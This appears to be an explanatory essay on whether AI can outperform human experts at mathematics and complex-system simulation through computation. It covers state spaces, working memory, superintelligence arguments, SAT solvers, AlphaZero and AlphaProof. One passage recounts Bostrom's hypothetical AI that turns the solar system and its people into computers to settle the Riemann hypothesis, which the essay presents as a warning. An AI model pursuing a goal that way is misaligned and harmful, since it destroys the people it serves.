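# Can AI outperform humans at mathematics and at simulating complex systems by using vast computation?

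## What the claim is and how to test it

Computers can do far more calculation than people, and some researchers expect this to let artificial intelligence (AI) beat human experts at problems with too many variables for a person to think through. In mathematics, the claim is that AI with enough computation can prove theorems and find objects that mathematicians could not. In science, the claim is that AI can predict how complex systems will behave better than the people who study them can with their present methods. A complex system, such as the atmosphere, a living cell or an economy, has many parts that act on one another.

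The mathematical half of the claim became hard to dismiss in 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. One explanation for such results is the number of attempts. After an AI breakthrough on the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old question about polynomials, Olivia Buzek of IBM said that the problem had not been beyond humans: "It's just that the model tried more things."

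The boldest claim about simulating complex systems comes from Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), he conjectured that any pattern in nature can be "efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm", meaning one that runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one. Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, discuss a milder version, that perhaps most natural systems can be simulated or learned.

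Success at either mathematics or simulation is only weak evidence of success at the other. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on events in the world, and a computer can check it, while a forecast of an epidemic depends on measurements that people have to collect. Understanding AI raised a similar doubt, that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

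### Variables and state space

A variable is a quantity that has to be set or tracked to describe a problem or a system, such as the position of a switch, the air pressure over a town, or the price of wheat. The state space is the set of all combinations of values that the variables can take. Each new variable multiplies the number of combinations, so *n* switches, each either on or off, have 2ⁿ. Ten switches have 1,024 combinations, and three hundred have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. That is roughly twenty billion combinations for every atom in the observable universe, which holds about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

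No computer will ever go through such a list. A machine that had tried a billion billion combinations every second since the Big Bang would have had time for 118 switches but not for 119. The problems DeepMind is known for are far bigger. The board game Go has 361 points, each of them empty, black or white, and Hassabis puts the number of possible positions at 10¹⁷⁰. For a typical protein, a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, the estimate in the lecture is 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes. DeepMind therefore could not have used "vast computation" to try every possibility.

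The size of the state space is also a poor guide to difficulty. Suppose each of the 300 switches has its own lamp, and the task is to light all the lamps. Anyone can do it in a few minutes, one switch at a time. If all 300 switches are instead wired to a single lamp that lights for only one combination, the state space is the same size but the task is hopeless, because flipping a switch has no visible effect until all the others are right. Most real problems lie between these two cases, and where a problem lies affects its difficulty more than the number of variables does.

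A simulation follows a single path through the state space instead of searching all of it. To forecast the weather, a computer starts from today's state of the atmosphere, computes the state a few minutes later, and repeats. Adding a variable increases the work at each step, but usually by much less than a factor of two. A computer can therefore track millions of variables in a forecast and still fail at a puzzle with a few hundred. Forecasts go wrong for other reasons, such as errors in the starting state or incomplete knowledge of the rules.

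### How many variables a person can handle

The human side of the comparison starts with working memory, the small store of information that a person keeps active while thinking. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan argued from a wide range of experiments that it holds about four chunks on average. He described the better-known figure of seven, from George Miller in 1956, as a rough estimate and partly a rhetorical device. A chunk is whatever the mind treats as one unit, so a familiar word is one chunk even though it has many letters. The limit of four shows up only when an experiment stops people from rehearsing the items or grouping them into bigger chunks. Morey, AuBuchon and Elliott, in *The value of a simple theory of working memory* (2024), still give Cowan's range as three to five, and add that knowledge makes each chunk richer. *Modelling Working Memory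 Capacity* describes a continuing debate among psychologists over how to define and measure the limited resource.

Storing four things differs from reasoning about how four things affect one another, although *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge* (Halford, Cowan and Andrews, 2007) proposed that the two abilities have related limits. Halford's earlier paper with Wilson and Phillips, *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, measured the complexity of a mental step by the number of interacting variables a person must consider together to take it. In its example, the choice of a restaurant depends at its simplest on money. The importance of the occasion may matter too, but more for someone with plenty of money than for someone with little. Hunger may then change the effect of both. Because each added factor alters the effect of the others, a person can't settle them one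 by one.

Halford and three colleagues measured the limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). Participants saw bar graphs of made-up data on everyday topics and had to complete a verbal description so that it matched the graphs. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all used to reading such data. In one example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. That is a two-way interaction, and adding variables made it three-way, four-way or five-way. Every variable had two values. To separate the effect of complexity from that of the amount of material, the experimenters compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had the same number of bars and about as many words.

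Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. On five-way interactions, participants did no better than chance. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes a typical remark about the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". It also reports Halford's warning that an overloaded worker may keep working but switch to a simpler version of the task that leaves out some variables, and so make a wrong decision.

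Thirty people and one kind of puzzle are a small basis for a law of human thought, though the participants were experienced enough that inexperience cannot explain their failures. Halford went further than the data when he told the university that people could not understand a five-dimensional world. Mathematicians routinely prove theorems about spaces with five dimensions, or five thousand.

They manage it by two methods that Halford, Andrews and colleagues (2012) describe in *Computational models of relational processes in cognitive development*: splitting a task into parts and doing them in turn, and combining several variables into one. Speed is distance divided by time, which makes three variables, but a driver who thinks "60 kilometres an hour" is handling a single number. To work out what happens to the speed if the same trip takes half the time, the driver has to go back to distance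 and time. Writing things down helps with both methods. So the limit of about four applies to what a person can consider at one moment, not to the size of the problems that people can solve over weeks with paper and colleagues.

A machine's advantage should therefore be greatest where the variables interact so tightly that splitting them up or grouping them together loses the answer. The claim is weaker because such problems are often hard for computers too, as in the example of the 300 switches on one lamp.

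### Three uses of computation

A machine can spend computation on applying a known rule, on searching, or on learning a pattern.

Applying a known rule requires only speed, not intelligence. Calculators do it, and so do programs that use a physical system's equations to compute its future in small steps, a method called numerical simulation. According to IBM Research's *AI for Physics and Engineering Simulations*, a single run may take weeks, and engineers cannot directly reuse the results for the next one. A computer also applies known rules when it verifies each step of a formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean.

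Searching means proposing candidate answers and testing each one. This is what Buzek meant by saying that the model "tried more things". It suits problems where a good answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. Without a reliable test, proposing more candidates only produces more wrong answers to sort through.

Learning means adjusting the numbers inside a model until it reproduces known examples, in the hope that it will then do well on new ones. Most of the computation happens before anyone asks the model a question. Hassabis and Manyika recount that AlphaFold trained on roughly 150,000 protein structures and could then propose a shape for an unfamiliar protein within seconds. It used learned regularities linking the sequence of a protein's building blocks to its final shape, rather than computing the folding process movement by movement.

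The best-known systems combine learning with search. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned which moves were plausible and looked ahead only along those lines of play. Hassabis considers a problem suitable for this approach if it has an enormous space of combinations, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. These conditions are demanding, and they show that computation is rarely the only ingredient. AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had spent decades determining in the laboratory, and there is no obvious way that extra computation could have replaced them. Alpöge steered Claude through much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Before crediting a result to vast computation, one therefore has to ask how much of it came from the data and how much from the people.

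### The rival and the measure

A fair test compares AI with an expert who has a computer and the best conventional software, such as a forecaster with a numerical weather model or a mathematician with a program for algebra. An unaided person is too weak a rival, because ordinary software without AI has applied known rules faster than people for decades. With a statistics program, one of Halford's participants could handle a five-way interaction as a routine calculation. In simulation research, the baseline is the established method that a new one must beat, and a weak baseline makes almost any new method look good.

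This point of comparison changes over time. Harris (2025), in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*, reported from a meeting in Heidelberg where speakers said that computers were already taking over many of the tasks that mathematicians used to do. The winning side is also often a team of humans and AI. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz on Alpöge and Claude: "A very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse." Such a result supports the claim that experts with AI outperform experts without it. The stronger claim that AI outperforms experts by itself needs cases where no person guided the AI.

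The clearest case of AI outperforming humans is solving a problem that experts had seriously tried and failed to solve. Solving a problem that few people had looked at is much weaker evidence. Where experts already have a working method, as in most simulation, AI can outperform it by being more accurate, faster or cheaper. Accuracy means agreement with what later happens or with experimental results, and the useful level depends on the job. For protein shapes, Hassabis put the threshold at an average error below about the width of an atom, since experimentalists had little use for anything coarser. Speed and cost depend on how training is counted. A model that answers in seconds may have taken months to train, which is worthwhile for predicting 200 million proteins but not for ten.

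AI can win on one of these measures without winning on another. A learned simulator can be thousands of times faster than solving the equations but less accurate, and whether that is progress depends on who needs the answer and how soon. The Riemann proof is correct, and a computer has checked every line, but the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł, also quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, objected that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that the proof does not answer this. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* notes that Alpöge himself did not yet fully understand the mathematics in it. Counting theorems would not settle the matter either. Live Science's opinion article *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that AI could produce hundreds of thousands of variations on a known theorem and add very little to mathematics.

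Hassabis has a harder measure in mind, which is whether AI can ask the right question. In the conversation with Manyika, published early in 2026, he called this the hardest part of science and doubted that AI systems could yet come up with a conjecture as deep as the Riemann hypothesis. The November proof does not resolve that doubt, because Bernhard Riemann had posed the question.

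## Arguments that more computation would beat human thought

Well before AI was proving famous conjectures, several writers argued that machines with enough computing power would have to overtake people. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay with the same title as a later book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that human brain power is the main limit on how fast civilization develops, a starting point most of these writers share. If he is right, anything that supplies more thinking should speed up discovery of every kind.

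The arguments differ in how computation is supposed to supply the thinking. They also depend on the machine having a way to recognise success, known rules to reason from, or data to learn from, because with none of these it could compute for ever without making progress.

### Faster minds and more of them

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three forms a superhuman mind could take. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes them: a speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster; a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together; and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

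The argument from speed assumes that a computer can run a program with all the abilities of a human mind, and that electronic parts work much faster than brain cells. The program could then have the same thoughts in less time. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* gives Bostrom's figures of at most 200 signals a second for a neuron and two billion cycles a second for a microprocessor, a ratio of ten million. Because neurons are this slow, anything the brain does in under a second can take only about a hundred steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once.

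Even if a computer's parts run ten million times faster than the brain's, a program wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster, because nobody knows how many chip operations one step of thought requires. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) collected estimates of the computing power needed to run a mind at human speed. They ranged from 10¹¹ to 10²⁵ operations a second, with the highest for a detailed copy of a human brain. In theory, a computer doing 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly what the fastest machine managed in 2022, would run a mind ten million times faster than human speed if the lowest estimate is right, and ten million times slower if the highest is.

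Sotala points out that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month every year. A mind running at a million times human speed would get through a thousand years of thinking in under nine hours. A mathematician could use all of that time, since the next step of a proof requires only more thought, but to a biologist thinking that fast, a week's wait for cells to grow would feel like about 19,000 years. So the speed argument works for problems whose answer already follows from what the thinker knows, and much less well for the rest.

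The collective argument starts from copying. A person needs two or three decades of upbringing and training before doing skilled work, while another copy of a program needs only the hardware to run it. The conclusion that a million copies will outdo any human team depends on a premise about the work, which is that the copies can share it out and put the results back together. Sotala uses Amdahl's law to show how much this matters. If *n* processors can share a fraction *f* of a job, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

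1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If processors can share 95% of a task but the remaining 5% has to be done in sequence, a million processors finish it just under 20 times as fast as one. The usual reply, which Sotala takes from the computer scientist John Gustafson, is that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems rather than solve the old ones faster, and the part that has to be done in sequence often doesn't grow with the problem.

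Work on many unsolved problems is very easy to divide among computers, because no attempt has to wait for another. In December 2025, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures and might solve a few famous ones. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, AI helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems between September and November 2026. A single long proof is harder to divide, because its later steps build on the earlier ones.

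Copies of a model also tend to think alike. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says that people approach mathematics in many different ways, so someone can prove a theorem that a stronger colleague missed. He counts only three or four models that are reasonably good at mathematical problems, and they vary much less than people do. A million copies of one model may therefore all get stuck at the same place.

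Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, describes a different advantage of copies in an interview for Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*. He says that copies of a network can each study different data and then pool the resulting adjustments. For a network with a trillion adjustable numbers, or weights, each exchange carries about a trillion bits of information, compared with perhaps a hundred in a spoken sentence. But pooling keeps the copies identical, so they all learn more without gaining the fresh approach that Litt has in mind.

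### Better minds

Bostrom's quality superintelligence is the hardest of the three to derive from computing power. It requires the premise that human minds are far from the best possible. Bostrom defends this premise on evolutionary grounds, arguing in a passage reproduced on organism.earth that humans are probably the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilization, and filled that role because they got there first. The argument also requires a way for extra hardware to produce extra ability. Bostrom suggests larger working memory, since a digital mind that could hold more than a person's few chunks of information might see at a glance relationships that people have to work through laboriously. However, according to the passage in AI Impacts, comparing human working memory directly with a computer's memory chips would be misleading.

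A remark by the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating suggests that the limit Halford found with bar graphs may also matter in research. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. Keating told Hindustan Times that the proof uses ideas people had toyed with but perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity to put together". Mental capacity is only one of the three explanations he gives, and the model may simply have tried more combinations.

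More hardware can also matter less than better algorithms. Sotala cites a report by the US President's science advisers on a standard test problem in production planning, which computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better machines accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

Bostrom's 2014 book also has the most extreme example of hardware replacing ideas. An AI with the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computers, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, says the idea possibly goes back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The scenario is a warning about machines that pursue a single goal, not an estimate of how much computation a proof would need. Alpöge and Claude used far less.

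A solar system of computers could approach the Riemann hypothesis in two ways. The hypothesis says that the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, an infinite set of points, all lie on one line. Computers that only calculated these zeros one after another might find one off the line and so refute the hypothesis, but they could never prove it that way because they would never finish the list. Computers searching for a proof could succeed, provided that they could tell a correct proof from a wrong one.

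### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton argued from the record of AI research, whereas Bostrom and Sotala reasoned about machines that did not exist. Sutton is a computer scientist and a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) starts from the premise that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Sutton argues that search and learning keep improving with more computation, while knowledge that researchers build into a program by hand helps at first, then stops helping and eventually hinders progress. He concludes that general methods relying on search and learning are the most effective in the long run, by a wide margin.

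The evidence comes from four fields. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Twenty years later, massive search also succeeded in Go, combined with learning from games that a program played against itself. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from images replaced features that researchers had designed.

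Sutton's examples are mostly contests between one kind of AI and another. Programs beat the best human players at chess and Go, but progress in speech recognition wasn't a victory over human experts, since almost everyone can recognize speech. Sutton's lesson is therefore about how to build AI. To conclude that AI will beat experts at a given problem, one also has to show that the problem provides what search or learning requires.

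In Sutton's examples, more computation did beat human thought. Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate as many games as it has time for. Speech and vision have no such rules, and progress in them depended on collections of data. Hinton says in *Machine Learning* that neural networks succeeded at speech before vision partly because a US defence research project had left behind millions of recorded examples. Vision followed in 2012, when a network built by two of Hinton's students cut the error rate on a large public collection of images from about 25% to about 15%. The network needed both those images and the graphics chips it ran on, which Hinton had been recommending to colleagues as about thirty times faster for such work.

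The economist Brad DeLong, reposting Sutton's essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (DeLong, 2025), asks which problems the lesson holds for and suggests that finding this boundary may produce a new bitter lesson. Cheaper computation does little for a plain search in which every new variable doubles the work. If the price falls a thousandfold, the same money covers only about ten more variables. Learning can help by making most of the search unnecessary, as it did for AlphaGo. In a StarTalk conversation transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Hinton makes the same point about chess, saying that DeepMind's later AlphaZero plays better than the 1997 program without such huge searches.

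Sotala's position is closer to Sutton's than it seems. Sotala argues that specialised methods are far more effective than general ones, because a method that exploits the regularities of its subject can rule out many possibilities without trying them. But Sotala imagines a machine that designs its own specialised methods, and Sutton wants machines to discover such regularities without being given them. It is unclear what a machine can discover them from once it has used up the examples that people have collected.

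### Mathematics as a closed world

Hinton argues that in some fields AI can generate its own examples to learn from. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports a talk that Hinton gave in New York in May 2026, shortly after an AI had settled a Paul Erdős problem using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply. Hinton called mathematics a closed system, in which an AI can invent conjectures, test them, learn from its failures and repeat the process without limit. He predicted that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade.

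The StarTalk conversation explains the comparison with Go. Early neural networks for Go learned to imitate experts' moves. A program trained that way never gets much better than the experts, and it eventually runs out of their games to learn from. When a program plays against itself, every game provides new evidence about which moves are good. Hinton compares this to a nuclear reactor that makes its own fuel.

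The argument thus depends on the premise that a machine can both set itself mathematical problems and check its own answers. The second part is easier to defend, because a machine can reliably check even a proof too long for people to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation behind the Lean language confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after Alpöge announced it.

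Mathematics is less like Go when it comes to setting the problems. A game of Go ends after a few hundred moves with a winner, so the program always learns something. A conjecture can remain unproved for centuries, and a failed attempt to prove it doesn't show that it is false. Kurt Gödel also showed in 1931 that, if the usual axioms are consistent, some statements can't be proved or refuted from them. A machine could avoid much of this by giving itself problems just beyond its present ability and gradually making them harder. It would then need some way to tell which problems are worth solving, which the rules of mathematics don't provide.

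For this reason, Asterisk's *Automating Math* treats it as an open question whether AI can "solve" mathematics as it has essentially solved chess and Go, which are narrow and closed by comparison. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying, after the company's results in the autumn of 2026, that mathematics is still not solved and that OpenAI's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". Hinton's ten-year forecast already looks too cautious for proving theorems, but the argument gives much less reason to expect that a machine will choose good questions.

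Hinton wants to extend the idea to everything people can put into words. A language model could reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that conflicts with another. The conflict would reveal an error, and the model could improve by correcting it, without new data from outside. By Lichtenberg's account, Hinton thinks models could become "hugely smarter" in this way.

The weakness is that beliefs can agree with one another and still be false. A contradiction shows that at least one belief is wrong, but not which one. In mathematics, the model can recheck the steps until it finds the error. If its beliefs about a drug contradict each other, someone may have to test the drug on patients. Hinton knows the difference between reasoning and testing, and complained on StarTalk that philosophy, unlike physics, has no experiments to settle its disagreements.

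### What thinking cannot replace

The writer Kevin Kelly based a general objection on this difference. His essay *Thinkism* (2008) attacked the expectation that a superhuman AI would soon cure ageing or cancer. Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a lack of intelligence keeps such problems from being solved. He argued that no mind, however powerful, could work out how the body ages just by thinking about published research, because the necessary facts are not in it. Someone has to do the experiments, and their speed is limited by how fast living cells change. Physicists, similarly, have to build enormous machines to find out how particles behave. Kelly accepts that AI would speed science up, but denies Bostrom's premise that intelligence is the chief limit.

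A simulation can replace an experiment, and run as fast as the hardware allows, when scientists know the rules well enough to program them. Otherwise, the simulation only shows what follows from their guesses, and they need experiments to test those guesses. A model that learns from data, as AlphaFold did, does not need programmed rules, but it still needs data from experiments.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the same problem in more detail in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Just as economists ask how much one more worker or field would add to a farm's output, Amodei asked what extra intelligence would add when other things stay scarce, and listed what could hold it back. Experiments on cells and animals can only run so fast. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between their many ideas. Some systems are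 so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. People also impose limits through laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits. Finally, more intelligence cannot change the laws of physics.

A search for proofs faces few of these obstacles beyond the speed and cost of its hardware, while an epidemic forecast faces most of them. Other critics consider some of the limits permanent. Stephen Wolfram argues that the behavior of certain systems can be found only by running them step by step, and the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among its members.

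Amodei is more hopeful than Kelly. He expects these obstacles to be severe at first but to ease partly as AI designs better instruments, finds experiments that need fewer animals or less time, and learns more from each result. He forecast that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. That would transform medicine, but it is a speed-up of about ten times, compared with the ten-million-fold difference in speed between Bostrom's microprocessor and his neuron.

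Hinton's point about copies is another reply to Kelly. In *Machine Learning*, Hinton accepts that a machine acting in the real world cannot gain experience faster than the world allows. He concludes that sharing becomes more valuable there, because thousands of copies can each gain different experience and pool it. This would help a great deal with questions that divide into many small ones. If a cell culture takes a week, ten thousand cultures can test ten thousand drugs in that week. It would help much less with the long-term effects of one drug or with next year's weather, because adding observers does not let anyone see the results sooner.

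Mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to the rest of science. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson* (2026) presents AI's much faster progress in mathematics as a preview of its progress in other fields. That follows only if other fields can also recognise success quickly, and an earlier episode, *Terence Tao* (2026), gives a counterexample from astronomy. Confirming that the planets go round the Sun took an extremely long time, and meanwhile a better theory could make worse predictions. Copernicus put the Sun in the middle but kept the planets on combinations of circles. His system was hardly more accurate than the old Earth-centred one for decades, until Johannes Kepler introduced ellipses, so a machine that judged theories only by their predictions would have had little reason to prefer it.

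## How machines search spaces too large to list

No computer can try 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so a program that solves a problem of that size must skip almost all of them. It can skip a block of combinations without losing a solution if logic shows that all of them fail. When logic alone rules out too little, the program can also skip combinations that look unpromising. This can miss a solution, but it works on many such problems, and models that learn from experience have made it far more reliable.

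### Ruling out combinations by logic

A SAT solver is a program that works out whether any combination of true and false values for a set of variables satisfies every rule in a list. (SAT is short for satisfiability.) Engineers use these solvers to check computer chip designs, and mathematicians have used them to settle questions about whole numbers.

One such question is whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which *a*² + *b*² = *c*². The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for the answer. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The answer is therefore no, because a colouring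 of all the whole numbers would include one of the first 7,825.

Each number becomes a variable, true for red and false for blue. Each triple adds two rules, one requiring at least one of its numbers to be red and the other requiring at least one to be blue. The solver starts by choosing a colour for some number, then looks for rules that force the colour of another. If it has made 625 and 7,800 red, 7,825 has to be blue, because 625² + 7,800² = 7,825². One forced colour may force others, and the solver follows these consequences until they run out or contradict each other. Suppose it has also made 5,180 and 5,865 blue. These two form another triple with 7,825, which now has to be red as well as blue. The solver traces the contradiction to the four colours that caused it and records a new rule forbidding that combination. Then it backtracks, undoing recent choices until it can use the new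 rule to try a different combination.

The new rule forbids one of the 16 combinations of four variables, which removes a sixteenth of the whole state space, whatever the colours of the thousands of other numbers. These four numbers also explain why no valid colouring extends to 7,825. Heule and colleagues found that in every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 625 and 7,800 share one colour while 5,180 and 5,865 share the other, which leaves no colour for 7,825.

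They first removed numbers that belong to only one triple, because such a number can always take whichever colour suits that triple. This left 3,745 numbers, which can still be coloured in about 10¹¹²⁷ ways. They then split the problem into a million cases, each with the colours of between 12 and 49 numbers already fixed, and 800 processor cores worked through the cases in about two days. They estimated that the work would have taken 300,000 processor-hours with the solver's standard method of choosing which numbers to fix. After they tuned that method by hand for this problem, it took 35,000.

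The resulting proof filled almost 200 terabytes. The researchers described such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" to a human, and left open whether a readable proof exists. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that a formally verified checker took 2,608 processor-days to confirm the million cases, about five times as long as regenerating the proof.

SAT solvers work only on problems that can be written with a finite list of true-or-false variables, and they can fail on the hardest of these. Graham's question was about infinitely many numbers, but a finite set of them happened to be enough to answer it. Most theorems can't be reduced to a finite case in this way, and Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, caution that the power of these solvers does not carry over to theorem proving in general. Carnegie Mellon University's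 *From Proof to Program*, which describes Heule's later work, similarly distinguishes exhaustive search from proofs that need "insight and structure".

### Estimating which moves are worth trying

A typical chess position allows about 35 moves. Looking ten moves ahead for each player means 20 steps, which gives 35²⁰, or about 10³¹, paths. A program that examined 70 million paths a second would need more than three million billion years. If it kept only the three most promising moves at each step, it would have 3²⁰ paths, or about 3.5 billion, and would finish in 50 seconds.

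The saving is useless if the program discards the right move. Suppose the three moves it keeps at each step have a 95% chance of including the right one, independently of the other steps. The program then has a 36% chance of keeping the right path through all 20 steps. If the chance at each step is 99%, the overall chance rises to 82%. A small improvement in the estimates can therefore help more than a much faster computer.

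In guided search, a learned model decides which few possibilities to try. AlphaZero, described by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, uses a neural network that takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's likely result. The program then explores many imagined continuations. At each position it follows the move with the highest score, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give in a form close to

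*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*).

*Q* is the average result found so far after that move, *P* is the probability the network assigns to it, *N* is the number of visits to the position, and *n* is the number of times the search has already tried the move. The factor *c* controls how much the search explores less-tried moves.

In a position with 100 visits and *c* = 1, move A has an average result of 0.50, a probability of 0.6 and 60 tries, which gives it a score of about 0.60. Move B has a lower average result (0.45) and a lower probability (0.1), but the search has tried it only three times, so its score is 0.70. The search therefore tries B next. If B's average result is the same after three more tries, its score drops just below A's and the search returns to A. The search tries moves with poor estimates less often but doesn't rule them out, so it can recover from some of the network's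 mistakes.

AlphaZero improved its estimates by playing against itself. Its network learned from these games to predict the final result and to give higher probabilities to the moves that the search had favoured. Better estimates improved the next search, which produced better games to learn from.

In the published match, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, with one minute per move. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, almost 900 times as many. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

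People had written and tuned Stockfish's formula for judging positions and its rules for cutting off bad lines, so the match compared hand-made guidance with learned guidance. AlphaZero examined fewer positions but did not do proportionately less computation, because running a large neural network takes far more arithmetic than applying Stockfish's formula. The programs also ran on different hardware, AlphaZero on four of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, and Stockfish on 64 processor threads. AlphaZero had done much of its computation before the match, when Silver and colleagues used 5,000 TPUs to generate the training games.

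Shogi, or Japanese chess, is another example of how little the size of a state space reveals about how quickly a machine can master a game. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of positions at 10⁷¹ for shogi and 10⁴⁷ for chess. Yet AlphaZero overtook the leading shogi program after less than two hours of training and needed four hours to overtake the chess program Stockfish.

### From chess moves to proof steps

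A program can treat proving a theorem as a one-player game. The position consists of the facts established so far and the goals still to prove, and a move is a step of reasoning. The possible sequences of steps multiply even faster than sequences of moves in chess. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, identify this growth as the main obstacle for the theorem-proving programs that followed the first attempts in the 1950s.

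DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean. Its network suggests steps and estimates how many more the proof will need. A step can be almost any piece of Lean code, such as an instruction to consider the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1, so AlphaProof cannot list every step the way AlphaZero lists the legal moves in chess. Instead, it samples the network's suggestions, and samples more at positions that the search visits often. A step may also split a goal into several parts, all of which need proofs. The search then favours the part that looks hardest, because proving the easy parts is no use if the hard one can't be proved.

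AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems because mathematics has no single starting position from which a program can play itself. A language model translated about a million human-written problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. The training program gave priority to new problems and to those that AlphaProof solved on only some attempts, which kept the practice near the limit of its ability.

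The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to one TPU running for that many days, and made later searches much shorter. Hubert and colleagues report that the final version solved about 30% of a set of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, with only 300 simulated paths per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

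For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also keeps training while it tries to solve them. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof practises on these and the original, using each verified proof to adjust its network. The network that guides the search therefore adapts to that one problem, whereas in ordinary search it stays the same however long the search runs.

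At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after people had translated them into Lean. It took two to three days on each, far longer than contestants get. One of the three was the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof failed on both problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. A separate program solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold.

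### Searching by rewriting programs

In some problems, the goal is to find an object instead of a proof, such as the densest packing of shapes in a box. The traditional approach is to start with any legal arrangement, make a small change, keep the change if it improves the result, and repeat. This often ends at an arrangement that no small change can improve, even though a much better one exists.

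DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for good objects by changing the programs that produce them, instead of changing the objects directly. It keeps a collection of these programs and gives some of the better ones to a language model, which writes altered versions. A separate scoring program, usually supplied by the user, runs each version and measures what it produces. The better versions become the starting points for the next round.

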